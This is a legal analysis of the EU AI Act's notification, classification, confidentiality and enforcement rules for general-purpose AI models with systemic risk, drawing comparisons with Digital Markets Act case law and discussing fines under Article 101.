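A provider that notifies before training, as it usually must, benefits less from this. Suppose it notifies in January and releases the model in September. The guidelines compare the finished model's forecast capabilities with January's leading models, although the leading models will probably be better by September. The provider could ask the Commission to take the expected improvement into account, but the wording does not require the Commission to do so.

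A provider may also get only one chance to contest the classification. Article 52(2) allows it to present arguments "with its notification", and recital 112, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, likewise places the provider's case "in the context of that notification". The right to request a reassessment belongs only to providers of models that the Commission designated under Article 52(4). Article 52 does not expressly let a provider reopen a rejected case later on the ground that its model has become ordinary. The provider would have to persuade the Commission informally or wait for a higher threshold.

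### The procedure and its effects

The European Commission describes the procedure in its guidelines.

1. The provider sends its arguments together with the notification.
2. The Commission assesses them.
3. If it intends to reject them, it sends the provider a draft decision. The provider can respond and can see the Commission's file, except for information that the Commission has to keep confidential.
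4. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments and gives its reasons.

The rights in the third step come from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees good administration. The 2026 implementing regulation also provides for written observations and access to the file, as the Future of Life Institute notes, but it does not cover disputes over classification.

Access to the file may be of limited use to the provider. The Commission might compare the model with a competitor's unpublished test results, which the provider would probably not see in full. The provider could still ask for a summary that lets it respond to them.

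Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, and sending arguments does not suspend the Article 55 duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end when it informs the provider. The guidelines do not make an acceptance retroactive, so a provider that ignored its duties while it waited could still be in breach for that period. The company in the January example would have five weeks between notifying and passing the threshold. If the Commission accepted its arguments within that time, the duties would never begin, but the company can't count on an answer that soon.

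Acceptance also comes with conditions. The provider has to notify the Commission again in two situations:

- The facts behind the decision change substantially, or the provider learns that they will.
- It becomes known that the decision relied on information that was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

For example, if the Commission accepts a provider's arguments based on a forecast score of 62% and the finished model scores 83%, the provider has to send the new results, and the Commission can reverse its decision. The same could happen after release if another round of reinforcement learning greatly improves the model. Because the guidelines do not specify how large a change must be to require an update, a provider would benefit from proposing a figure in its original arguments, such as ten points on the main tests. The Commission can also designate the model later under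 the criteria in Annex XIII, even if the provider submits no new facts.

### How convincing the arguments must be

Under its guidelines, the Commission considers whether the provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52. The Commission presumably borrowed the phrase from Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's 2022 law on very large online platforms, which has almost the same wording.

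The DMA works similarly to the AI Act. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper", roughly one that runs a platform businesses depend on to reach their customers, if it exceeds certain thresholds for size and number of users. The company can send arguments against the presumption with its notification, and these must also be "sufficiently substantiated".

#### The ByteDance case

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, exceeded the DMA thresholds but argued that it was not a gatekeeper. The Commission found its arguments insufficient and designated it as a gatekeeper in September 2023. ByteDance asked the General Court to annul the decision and lost (General Court, 2024, Case T-1077/23).

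ByteDance argued that its global market value came mainly from its business in China, and that its low turnover in the EU showed it had no significant impact there. The General Court rejected this argument, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. ByteDance also argued that TikTok's market position was not yet entrenched, according to *Hearing*, the Court of Justice's notice of the appeal.

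The judgment matters to AI providers for its standard of proof. A company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in doubt, according to *The DMA's little piece of heaven*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on the ruling. The General Court considered this standard high but achievable.

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which heard the case in May 2026. In a non-binding opinion on 15 October, Advocate General Biondi advised the court to dismiss the appeal on the points it had asked about. Schrepel (2026) analyses the opinion in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*. ByteDance wanted doubts about the presumption to be enough to rebut it. Biondi would require arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses", though not near-certainty. Biondi also called the General Court's use of the word "exceptionally"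 "unfortunate". If the Court of Justice agreed, that would help AI providers, because Article 52(2) of the AI Act uses the same word.

Biondi also concluded that a company must send all its evidence with its notification. If the courts read the AI Act the same way, a provider that notifies before training could not add the finished model's test results later and would have to make its whole case with forecasts. A provider should therefore state in its notification which results will follow and when, and ask the Commission to wait for them. Article 52 does not forbid this, though it may not work.

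#### Where the comparison breaks down

According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small*, the Commission can accept a company's arguments outright under the DMA, as it did for Samsung, or reject them, as it did for ByteDance. As a third option, it can open a market investigation if the arguments manifestly call the presumption into question. Biondi thinks it must do so in that case.

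The AI Act has no investigation like the DMA's, so an argument that would only lead to further investigation under the DMA would have to decide the whole case under Article 52. A provider could therefore argue that serious doubt about the presumption is enough to win. The Commission could reply that Article 52(2) requires a provider to "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, which is more than raising a doubt. This reply fits the text of the Act better, but the Commission would be in an awkward position if it applied a stricter test than the one in its own guidelines.

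An AI provider could also argue that the DMA standard is too unusual for a court to extend to a different field. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" in only one, the ByteDance judgment. In ordinary EU competition law, the authority must prove an infringement, and companies can submit new evidence later, even in court. Schrepel considers the DMA, as Biondi reads it, the reverse of this. The best counterargument is that the two laws have similar wording.

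#### What happens in court

In September 2023 the Commission designated Meta as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) for its Messenger and Marketplace services. It rejected Meta's arguments about both services without a market investigation (General Court, 2026, Case T-1078/23). Meta challenged the decision, and on 3 June 2026 the General Court upheld it for Messenger and annulled it for Marketplace (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court annuls the decision designating Meta as a gatekeeper*, 2026). An AI provider whose arguments the Commission rejects could likewise ask the court to annul the decision.

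Meta's partial victory came two years and nine months after the decision. According to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026), the ruling was largely procedural because the Commission had already withdrawn Marketplace's status a year earlier. A case that long could easily outlast the commercial life of an AI model, so for most providers, the arguments they send with the notification will matter far more than any later appeal.

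In the other case, the Commission decided in 2024 not to designate Microsoft's browser, Edge, although it met all the thresholds, according to *EU court ruling preserves status quo* by the Browser Choice Alliance, which wants Edge designated. Opera, a rival browser company, challenged the exemption and lost in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*). A company can therefore rebut a presumption of this kind, and the exemption can survive a competitor's challenge.

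### A model just above the threshold in late 2026

The guidelines predate the duty to notify, so they describe no actual decisions on providers' arguments. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish such decisions. If the Commission accepted a provider's arguments, the public might learn of it only from the provider.

The provider of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should have a reasonable chance of successfully contesting the classification under the criteria in the guidelines. The Commission takes into account how far a model exceeds the threshold, and this one exceeds it by only 10%. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, used about four times the threshold. A new model trained with about a quarter of that compute is not obviously among the most advanced in the world.

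But a provider will not succeed by relying only on its model's low compute. Developers now get more capability from each operation than they did in 2024, through better data, distillation and reinforcement learning. The provider would also be arguing, in effect, that the 10^25 FLOP threshold is out of date. Article 52(2) concerns the "specific characteristics" of one model, and the Commission can answer that the Act has a separate procedure for raising the threshold.

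The strength of the case depends mostly on test results. The assessments in this table are inferences from the guidelines.

| Situation of a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Strength of the case |
|---|---|
| The finished model scores far below the leaders on a broad set of hard tests, with tools and reasoning time. | Strong |
| The provider has only forecasts, but they show a wide gap even with generous assumptions about post-training. | Fair |
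| The model is behind on average but matches the leaders at finding flaws in software. | Weak |
| The model is a student of a much larger one and scores nearly as well. | Very weak |

The third situation is the most debatable because the Act does not specify whether a model must match the most advanced models in all capabilities or only in an important one. A provider could point out that the definition of high-impact capabilities refers to capabilities in general. However, the Act regulates these models because of the harm they could do, and a model that can break into computer systems as well as any other can do much of that harm. The Commission would be unlikely to exempt such a model because it is weak at other tasks, such as writing essays.

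Whether to contest the classification also depends on what the provider would gain. A large company that already meets the Article 55 duties for its other models gains little from exempting one more. It would also have to reveal details of the model's architecture and training methods, and keep checking whether the facts had changed. A small developer with a single model just over the threshold has more to gain, especially if the model is open source, because if the Commission agreed, the developer would also regain the exemptions that open-source providers lose when their model has systemic risk. Such a developer should still prepare to meet the Article 55 duties on time, since they may begin before the Commission answers.

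## Confidentiality and the public list of models

The European Commission learns from an early notification that an unannounced model exists, how much compute the provider will use on it and often roughly when its release is planned. If a company notifies the Commission on 25 January 2027 and plans to release the model on 1 September, a leak could give its competitors seven months' warning.

The compute figure alone is useful to a competitor. A competitor that knows from press reports that a provider has 10,000 H100 chips can work out that a run of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP will take about 90 days and, at an illustrative price of two dollars per chip-hour, cost about $43 million. The description of the method can reveal more. A provider that calculates compute from the architecture discloses the number of parameters, which helps competitors estimate the cost of running the model. A company that modifies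 someone else's model may also have to disclose which one it chose.

### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*) requires the Commission, national market surveillance authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. They must protect trade secrets, other confidential business information and intellectual property, including source code. The European Commission's *Recital 167* also lists national security and the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings as interests to protect.

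Articles 53 and 55 expressly apply Article 78 to the documents that providers supply under them. Article 52 has no such clause for notifications, but Article 78 should still apply to them because it covers all information that officials obtain while applying the Act.

Not everything in a notification is a trade secret. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A planned release date might not meet that definition, but it would still be confidential business information.

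Later paragraphs of Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality* require authorities to secure the data they collect against cyberattack and delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission may need to keep a notification for as long as the model is on the market, because the compute figure supports the model's classification. A company that abandons a training run has a better argument for early deletion.

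#### Exceptions

Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive lists exceptions to trade secret protection, including journalism and the exposure of wrongdoing in the public interest. An employee who reveals that a company hid a training run might rely on them. The exceptions probably do not let an official publish an ordinary notification, because officials have a separate duty of professional secrecy.

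Authorities may also exchange information with each other and issue warnings, and companies must still provide information that national criminal law requires. The last paragraph of *Article 78* lets the Commission and member states share confidential information, where necessary, with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. An American provider's notification could therefore reach a US regulator only under such an agreement.

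A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies because a bare claim of confidentiality often blocks access, while regulators may disclose only what is "strictly necessary". The post seems to misread Article 78(2) on the second point, since those words limit what authorities may request from companies, not what they may disclose. The first point is stronger, although the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has repeatedly criticised the Commission for accepting such claims too readily.

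#### Who may see a notification

Article 52 names only the Commission as a recipient. Other bodies may receive some of the information if their work requires it.

| Body | Why it might need the information |
|---|---|
| National authorities | They supervise products built on the model and can ask the AI Office to obtain information for them. |
| Scientific panel | Its independent experts advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. |
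| AI Board | It represents the member states, and the Commission informs it before acting on an alert from the panel. |
| Outside evaluators | The Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model. |

All of them must respect Article 78. None has an automatic right to a copy of every notification, and the Board can usually discuss a model without knowing how many parameters it has.

Sharing information with the Act's Advisory Forum is more delicate because its members include companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office updated the Forum on its enforcement activities. The Office can give such updates without naming unannounced models, and it would need a strong reason to tell a company about a competitor's plans.

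### Marking trade secrets

The Act does not prescribe how to mark confidential information. Sending a notification through EU SEND protects it in transit but does not determine what the Commission may disclose later. A provider should therefore mark the sensitive passages, give a reason for each and attach a version that omits those passages.

It helps to add a date or event after which the information will no longer be sensitive. The markings for the invented model Example-1 might look like this.

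| Information | Reason for confidentiality | Until |
|---|---|---|
| The model's existence and planned release date | Competitors could time their own releases to match. | The company announces the model. |
| Total training compute | It indicates the cost and length of the run. | The company publishes the figure, or it loses its commercial value. |
| Parameters and training tokens | They reveal running costs and part of the training method. | The same |
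| Name and email address of the contact | Personal data | No fixed date |
| Legal basis | None | Not applicable |

Marking every page "confidential" is less useful, because it doesn't help an official decide which lines to remove. The Court of Justice has also expected companies to give specific reasons. In 2020, it upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a report on a clinical study by PTC Therapeutics. The company had not shown concretely how disclosure would harm it.

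The provider's markings do not bind the Commission, but they show what the provider considers sensitive and why.

### Requests under the access-to-documents rules

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, a right of access to documents that the EU institutions hold, including those they received from others. A journalist, a researcher or a competitor's Dublin office could therefore request a copy of a provider's notification.

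1. The requester identifies the document and does not have to give a reason.
2. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can extend this by another 15 in exceptional cases. It consults the provider unless it is clear whether the document should be released.
3. If the Commission refuses, the requester has 15 working days to ask it to reconsider.
4. After a second refusal, the requester can go to the General Court or complain to the Ombudsman, whose findings are not binding.

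The process can take much longer in practice. *When AI meets weaponized incompetence* (Beckett, 2026) describes waits of months or years for replies to requests about nicotine policy. This is one frustrated applicant's account, but the European Ombudsman recorded a second decision that arrived almost four months late in an inquiry about a company's project application.

#### Grounds for refusal

Notifications are still subject to Regulation 1049/2001 on public access to documents, because Article 78 requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes that regulation. The Commission could invoke several of the regulation's exceptions to refuse access.

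| Exception | Argument for refusal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial interests | The notification would help competitors. | The argument weakens after release. |
| Inspections, investigations and audits | The Commission may be checking the model or its provider. | Receiving a routine notification is not an investigation. |
| Decision-making | The Commission has not yet ruled on the provider's arguments against classification. | Disclosure must seriously undermine the decision. |
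| Public security | Technical details could help someone steal or misuse the model. | An ordinary notification contains few such details. |

For the first three, the Commission must disclose the document anyway if there is an overriding public interest in doing so. It must also consider releasing part of the document, for example with the compute and the number of parameters blacked out.

A partial release works poorly before the model is announced. If the Commission replies that it holds one notification from a company but cannot release it, the requester learns that the company is probably training a very large model.

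#### Could the Commission refuse without reading the document?

The EU courts let the Commission presume that all documents of certain types are confidential, including those in merger and cartel files. If notifications qualified, the Commission would not have to examine each one. It could argue that the AI Act, like merger law, requires companies to submit sensitive information for a specific purpose and limits how that information can be used.

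The closest parallel is a journalist's request for the social network X's 2023 risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access* reports that the Commission refused to assess the document for disclosure, citing X's commercial interests, an ongoing investigation and an independent audit. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, considered this general presumption against disclosure unreasonable. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* adds that she wanted the widest possible access, including to parts that X had removed from its published version.

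Someone requesting access to a notification could make the same argument for individual assessment. But X had already published much of its report, whereas the AI Act does not require providers to publish notifications. The case is therefore a better precedent for requiring the Commission to assess a notification individually than for requiring it to release one.

In *Commission's refusal to give public access to lithium mining project application* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho found that the refusal was maladministration. In a separate inquiry, the Ombudsman accepted a refusal to release project documents because their limited information about environmental and social effects did not establish an overriding public interest. Anyone requesting a notification should therefore explain what the public would learn from it, even though the regulation does not require a reason at the outset.

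Timing also affects whether a request for access succeeds. In April 2023, a non-governmental organisation asked for the Commission trade department's correspondence about the proposed AI Act. The European Ombudsman closed the resulting case after the Commission agreed to wider access "given the passage of time". By the same reasoning, a request to see a notification is more likely to succeed a year after the model's release than during training.

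Neither the courts nor the Ombudsman appears to have ruled on a request for access to an Article 52 notification. The rules may also change, since Anjinho has called for an update of the 2001 regulation (The Brussels Times, *EU Ombudswoman calls for overhaul of outdated public access to documents law*, 2026).

### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it "up to date", while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The paragraph sets no deadline and does not specify what each entry should contain.

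The Commission does not appear to have published the list by early December 2026, 16 months after Chapter V began to apply. In April, neither its FAQ nor its web page about the guidelines mentioned a list. On 25 October, its web page for Article 52 linked to the guidelines but not to a list. The Commission also does not appear to have announced a publication date or explained the delay.

The European Commission has published other lists under the AI Act. Its July 2026 announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, came with the names of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content. Those organisations had signed voluntarily, so the Commission did not have to decide whether naming them would reveal a secret.

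The AI Office probably already has its own working list. Mätzler reports that in August the Office sent providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about the Article 55 duties. It must therefore have had some idea of who those providers were.

The European Parliament or a member state could formally call on the Commission to publish the list and sue it for failure to act if it did not respond within two months. The Commission could reply that Article 52(6) sets no deadline for publication, but a duty to keep a list "up to date" makes little sense if the Commission can postpone the first version indefinitely.

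#### What an entry would reveal

A minimal entry would list the model and its provider. It would not need to include the compute, although readers could infer that this was probably above 10^25 FLOP.

Even naming a model on the list is complicated, because the Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from one large pre-training run as the same model. If one entry named three products, competitors would learn that they shared a run, which the provider may have kept secret. Listing each product separately would avoid this, but readers might think that the provider had three models and needed three notifications.

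#### Models still in training

The company that notifies on 25 January 2027 shows when a model could appear on the list.

| Stage | Dates in 2027 | Could the Commission list it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model is below the threshold. | 25 January to 2 March | No, because it is not yet a model with systemic risk |
| The model has passed the threshold but is still in training. | 2 March to 1 May | Arguably, but confidentiality would normally prevent it |
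| Training is complete, but the model is unreleased. | 1 May to 1 September | The same |
| The model is on the EU market. | From 1 September | Yes |

The second and third stages are disputed because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes unreleased prototypes. But the Commission already applies the Article 55 duties before release, which suggests that the model belongs on the list.

The Commission can usually avoid settling the dispute over the definition, because the existence of an unannounced model is confidential business information. If the company has already announced that it is training the model, the confidentiality objection mostly disappears and the dispute matters more.

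A model that its developer uses only in-house may never have a release date, so it could stay off the list indefinitely even if the Commission considers it to be on the market. The Commission could state how many models it had withheld, without naming the companies, so that readers would know the list was incomplete.

#### Arguments for and against publication

A public list would help companies that build on other developers' models. When a company modifies a model whose training compute it cannot find out or estimate, the compute limit above which it becomes the provider of the modified model is 100 times higher if the original has systemic risk. The company therefore needs to know the original's classification before it starts.

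A company that builds a product on an open-source model could also use the list to check whether the developer owes it technical documentation.

Researchers could compare the list with their own estimates of training compute and ask about missing models. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. A list of names would show outsiders which models to examine, though it would not verify any figures. Until August 2027, researchers would have to allow for older models whose providers do not yet have to notify.

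The first argument for confidentiality is that publication can cause commercial harm. Mondaq's *Trade secrets in the AI era* points out that a trade secret keeps its value only while it remains secret, so a company cannot undo the damage by winning a court case after publication. This is a strong reason to keep compute figures and unannounced models confidential, but a weak reason to withhold the name of a model that customers can already buy.

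Publication could also make providers less open with the AI Office. The Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when discussions fall short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. A provider that feared disclosure would still have to notify, but it could leave out the optional breakdown of its compute or stop mentioning runs it had not yet approved. Publishing only the names of released models would give it little reason to withhold this information.

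## Late or missing notifications: detection, designation and fines

If a provider does not notify the Commission, the AI Office has to learn about the model in some other way. It cannot see a company's chip reservations or training logs, so it may not notice a missed notification until the model is on sale, and may never notice if the model stays in-house.

### How the AI Office can find out

The Office gets much of its information from talking to companies. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an answer on its help desk for the Act, describes "technical compliance dialogues" that the Office has held with providers since 2025. A company that discusses its next model in these meetings could hardly skip the notification without the staff noticing, but the dialogues don't help the Office detect a missing notification from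 a company that doesn't take part.

Other people can also alert the Office, but not every channel covers a missed notification.

| Channel | Who can use it | Does it cover a missed notification? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel | The panel's 60 independent experts | Yes |
| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with a provider | Probably |
| Complaints channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | Not directly |
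| Complaint Tool | Anyone | No, because it covers AI systems, not models |

The scientific panel can send a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification in Article 51. The second ground covers a missed notification. The alert has to describe the facts and give reasons, so the experts need some evidence of the model's compute or capabilities. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when the European Commission announced the start of enforcement in August 2026.

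Employees are the most likely to know about an undisclosed training run. The Whistleblower Tool accepts anonymous reports of violations that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. A report of a missed notification would be stronger if it explained what the model can do, because a missed notification may look harmless by itself.

Article 89(2) lets downstream providers complain about any infringement of the Act by a model provider, but the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers only Articles 53 to 55, which leaves out the notification duty in Article 52. A downstream provider can still raise a missing notification by complaining about a related breach. For example, if an open-source developer refuses to supply technical documentation, claiming the exemption for models without systemic risk, the downstream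 provider can argue under Article 53 that the model is above the threshold and therefore not exempt.

Complainants must identify themselves, which may deter them. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) warned that downstream companies often depend on the provider they would be reporting, and that the provider could retaliate with worse access, higher prices or a cancelled contract. Uuk recommended an express rule to keep complainants' identities confidential. The final regulation has no such rule, although the Commission promises on the channel's web page to handle complaints confidentially.

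#### Estimates by outsiders

Researchers can estimate a model's training compute from public information. This works well for open models, whose developers often publish the number of parameters and training tokens. A dense model with 120 billion parameters takes 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens. The lowest estimate the Commission's 30% margin allows its provider is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still above the threshold, so the provider should have notified the Commission.

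Estimates for closed models are much weaker. An outsider might know only that a company trained a model on 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days. Utilisation could have been anywhere between 20% and 60%, which puts the total between 5.1 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That estimate gives the AI Office good reason to ask the company about the model, but it doesn't prove a breach.

The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. The Commission's help desk mentions the duty to notify but not how many notifications the AI Office has received. That number should differ from Epoch AI's count even if every provider complies, because some older models do not need a notification until August 2027, some models are never released in the EU, and several products can share one notification. A gap between the two counts would therefore not be evidence that many providers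 had failed to notify unless someone checked each model.

#### Formal requests

If the Office suspects a problem, it can use Article 91 to demand documents and information from the provider. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls this power the foundation of the Act's enforcement, since the Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about how the provider trained its model.

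A provider might hesitate to answer the Commission because its compute figure would reveal that it missed a deadline, but EU competition law suggests that it must. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to demand facts and documents that help prove an infringement, though not an admission of guilt. Such facts would include the number of chips used and the length of a training run.

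Under Article 92, the Office can also demand access to the model if the information it has received is insufficient. The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 allows this access to include the weights and the hosting infrastructure. The weights show how many parameters a model has but not how many tokens the company trained it on, and the usual compute formula requires both. The Office would still need training logs, invoices or chip reservations to calculate the compute.

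### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, and calls the requests the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

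Cornelißen (2026) describes the requests in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), drawing on reports by Agence Europe. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that one set of questions concerned safety and security and the other mainly copyright and transparency. Most of the requests went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the Office. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

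Neither strand, as Regnier described it, dealt with notification. The requests are still relevant to it because, according to Mätzler, the extra Article 55 questions went only to providers of models with systemic risk. A company with an unnotified model above the threshold might have received only the ordinary questions and realized that the Office had misclassified it. It would then have had to decide whether to correct the mistake. Notifying at that point would be late but far safer than giving an answer that hides the model's compute.

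Each request was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a "simple" request and risks a fine only if its answer is incorrect or misleading. Under the AI Act, however, the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply with any request under Article 91, including one titled "simple".

*EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, by the testing and certification company Nemko, stresses that the requests are not findings against anyone. A provider that received one is not necessarily under suspicion.

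### Designation after a failure to notify

The European Commission notes in its guidelines that it has been able to designate unnotified models under Article 52(1) since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines.

This kind of designation only confirms an existing classification, so the Commission treats the extra duties as applying from the moment the model met the condition.

The company whose extra reinforcement learning pushed its model over the threshold on 30 June 2027 should have notified the Commission by 21 June. Suppose it did not, and the Commission designates the model on 1 March 2028. On the Commission's reading, the Article 55 duties have applied for eight months by then. If the company has not evaluated the model or assessed its risks in that time, it has breached Article 55 as well as Article 52, and the Article 55 breach may well be the more serious.

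The result is different when the Commission designates a model below the threshold under Article 52(4) because of its reach or abilities. Its provider had no duty to notify and could not have known that the Commission would designate the model.

| | Designation under Article 52(1) | Designation under Article 52(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | The model met the condition, but the provider did not notify. | The model is equivalent to the most advanced ones under the criteria in Annex XIII. |
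| Start of the extra duties | When the model met the condition | When the provider learns of the decision |
| Start in the example | 30 June 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| Has the provider already broken the rules? | Yes | No |
| Right to ask for a reassessment | None in the text | Yes, after six months |

The earlier start date fits the text of Article 51, and a later date would reward providers for not notifying. The earlier date can seem harsh on a provider that honestly believed its model was below the threshold, but fines require fault, as discussed below, which protects such a provider from the worst consequences.

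A provider that does not notify the Commission also loses its best opportunity to contest the classification, because it has to send its arguments with the notification. It still has the right to be heard before the Commission designates the model, and it can ask the General Court to annul the designation afterwards. Article 52 does not prevent a provider from filing a late notification with arguments attached, and if the Commission has not yet acted, doing so is better for the provider than waiting for a designation.

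Designation also fills a gap in the Commission's powers. Article 93 lets the Commission demand that a provider take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but does not mention Article 52, which contains the duty to notify. The Commission apparently cannot use Article 93 to order a company to notify, but it can make the notification unnecessary by designating the model on its own initiative.

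#### Reassessment

The provider of a model designated under Article 52(4) can ask the Commission to reconsider six months after the designation. It files the request through EU SEND and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". If the Commission designates a model on 1 March 2028, the provider can file a request from 1 September 2028. If the Commission then confirms the designation on 1 November, the provider can file another from 1 May 2029.

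Because the reasons must be "new", a provider cannot repeat its original argument. It could show that its model has lost most of its users or that competitors have far overtaken it, but it could not submit benchmark results it already had when the model was designated. Companies replace their models several times a year, so with six-month intervals between requests, some providers will probably retire a designated model before they get the designation removed.

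### Which failures the Commission can fine

The AI Act's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently done one of four things:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act (point a)
- failed to comply with a request under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information (point b)
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 (point c)
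- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation (point d)

The Commission confirms in its guidelines that it may fine a provider for failing to notify. Article 101 doesn't mention notification, but it allows fines for infringing the Act's "relevant provisions", and Article 52, which requires notification, is clearly one of them.

| Failure | Point that applies |
|---|---|
| The provider notifies three weeks late. | (a) |
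| The provider never notifies. | (a), and again for any Article 55 duties it has neglected |
| The provider gives a false compute figure in its notification. | (a) or (b), depending on the figure |
| The provider gives a false figure in reply to an information request. | (b) |

It is unclear whether point (b) covers false figures in a notification. It penalises "misleading information", but the phrase follows a reference to Article 91 requests. It could cover only replies to such requests, which would exclude notifications, or anything a provider tells the Commission. The narrower reading is more natural, and courts tend to interpret penalties strictly.

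If the narrow reading is right, the Commission has to rely on point (a) and show that the notification lacked "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". For example, a company that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP might report 1.1 × 10^25, hoping to persuade the Commission that its model is an unimportant one just above the threshold. The company could argue that it met the letter of Article 52(1), because even the false figure demonstrates that the model exceeds 10^25. The Commission could answer that a false figure demonstrates nothing, and it could reverse any decision based on the figure. To remove the doubt, it could also ask for the figure again under Article 91, since a second false answer would clearly fall under point (b).

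#### Intention and negligence

A provider can miss the two-week deadline without being at fault, because the period can start before the provider notices that its model has reached the threshold. However, the Commission can fine the provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

The Court of Justice interpreted the same words in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about EU privacy law. Regulators can fine a company that could not have been unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct, whether or not it knew it was breaking the law. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the court held that a company does not escape a fine because its lawyers misread the rules.

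Applied to notifications, these rulings would lead to different results in the following cases.

- A company documents an estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, monitors the run and notifies as soon as measurements show that the total has passed the threshold. It may have been late, but it was hardly negligent.
- A company leaves its private synthetic data out of the count because nobody read the annex to the guidelines. This looks like negligence.
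- A company knows that its model will pass the threshold and waits until launch day, on the theory that it is not a "provider" before release. It acted deliberately, and *Schenker* suggests that legal advice will not save it if the theory is wrong. The real ambiguity in the Act should count in its favour when the Commission sets the amount.

### The size of the fine

A fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million.

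| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €5 million | €150,000 | €15 million |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

Because of the fixed amount, a small developer with an annual turnover of €5 million could be fined up to €15 million, three times its turnover. For breaches of the rules on AI systems, Article 99 caps fines for small companies at the lower of the two limits. Article 101 has no such rule, perhaps because few small companies train large general-purpose models, so a small developer would have to rely on the requirement that fines be proportionate.

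Article 101 sets a single maximum fine for all four kinds of failure. Christoph describes a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore information requests or refuse access to a model. Those figures probably come from Article 99, where they apply to false information about AI systems.

The maximum fine for a large company also depends on which financial year counts as the "preceding" one, which Article 101 does not specify. In competition law, it is the year before the Commission's decision, not the year before the breach. If the same applies here, the maximum for a fast-growing company rises while the investigation continues. A company whose turnover grows from €4 billion in 2026 to €12 billion in 2027 would face at most €120 million if the Commission decided in 2027, and €360 million if it decided in 2028.

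Article 101 also does not specify whether to use the turnover of the company that provides the model or of its whole corporate group. Christoph assumes the group's turnover and calculates a maximum fine of more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. Competition law supports this reading because it treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one business. But Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers", and a provider under the Act is a particular person or body. A subsidiary with little revenue of its own could use this wording to argue for a much lower maximum.

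#### Factors

The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and must respect proportionality. It must also consider commitments the provider made in a code of practice or in a dialogue with the Commission about a systemic risk.

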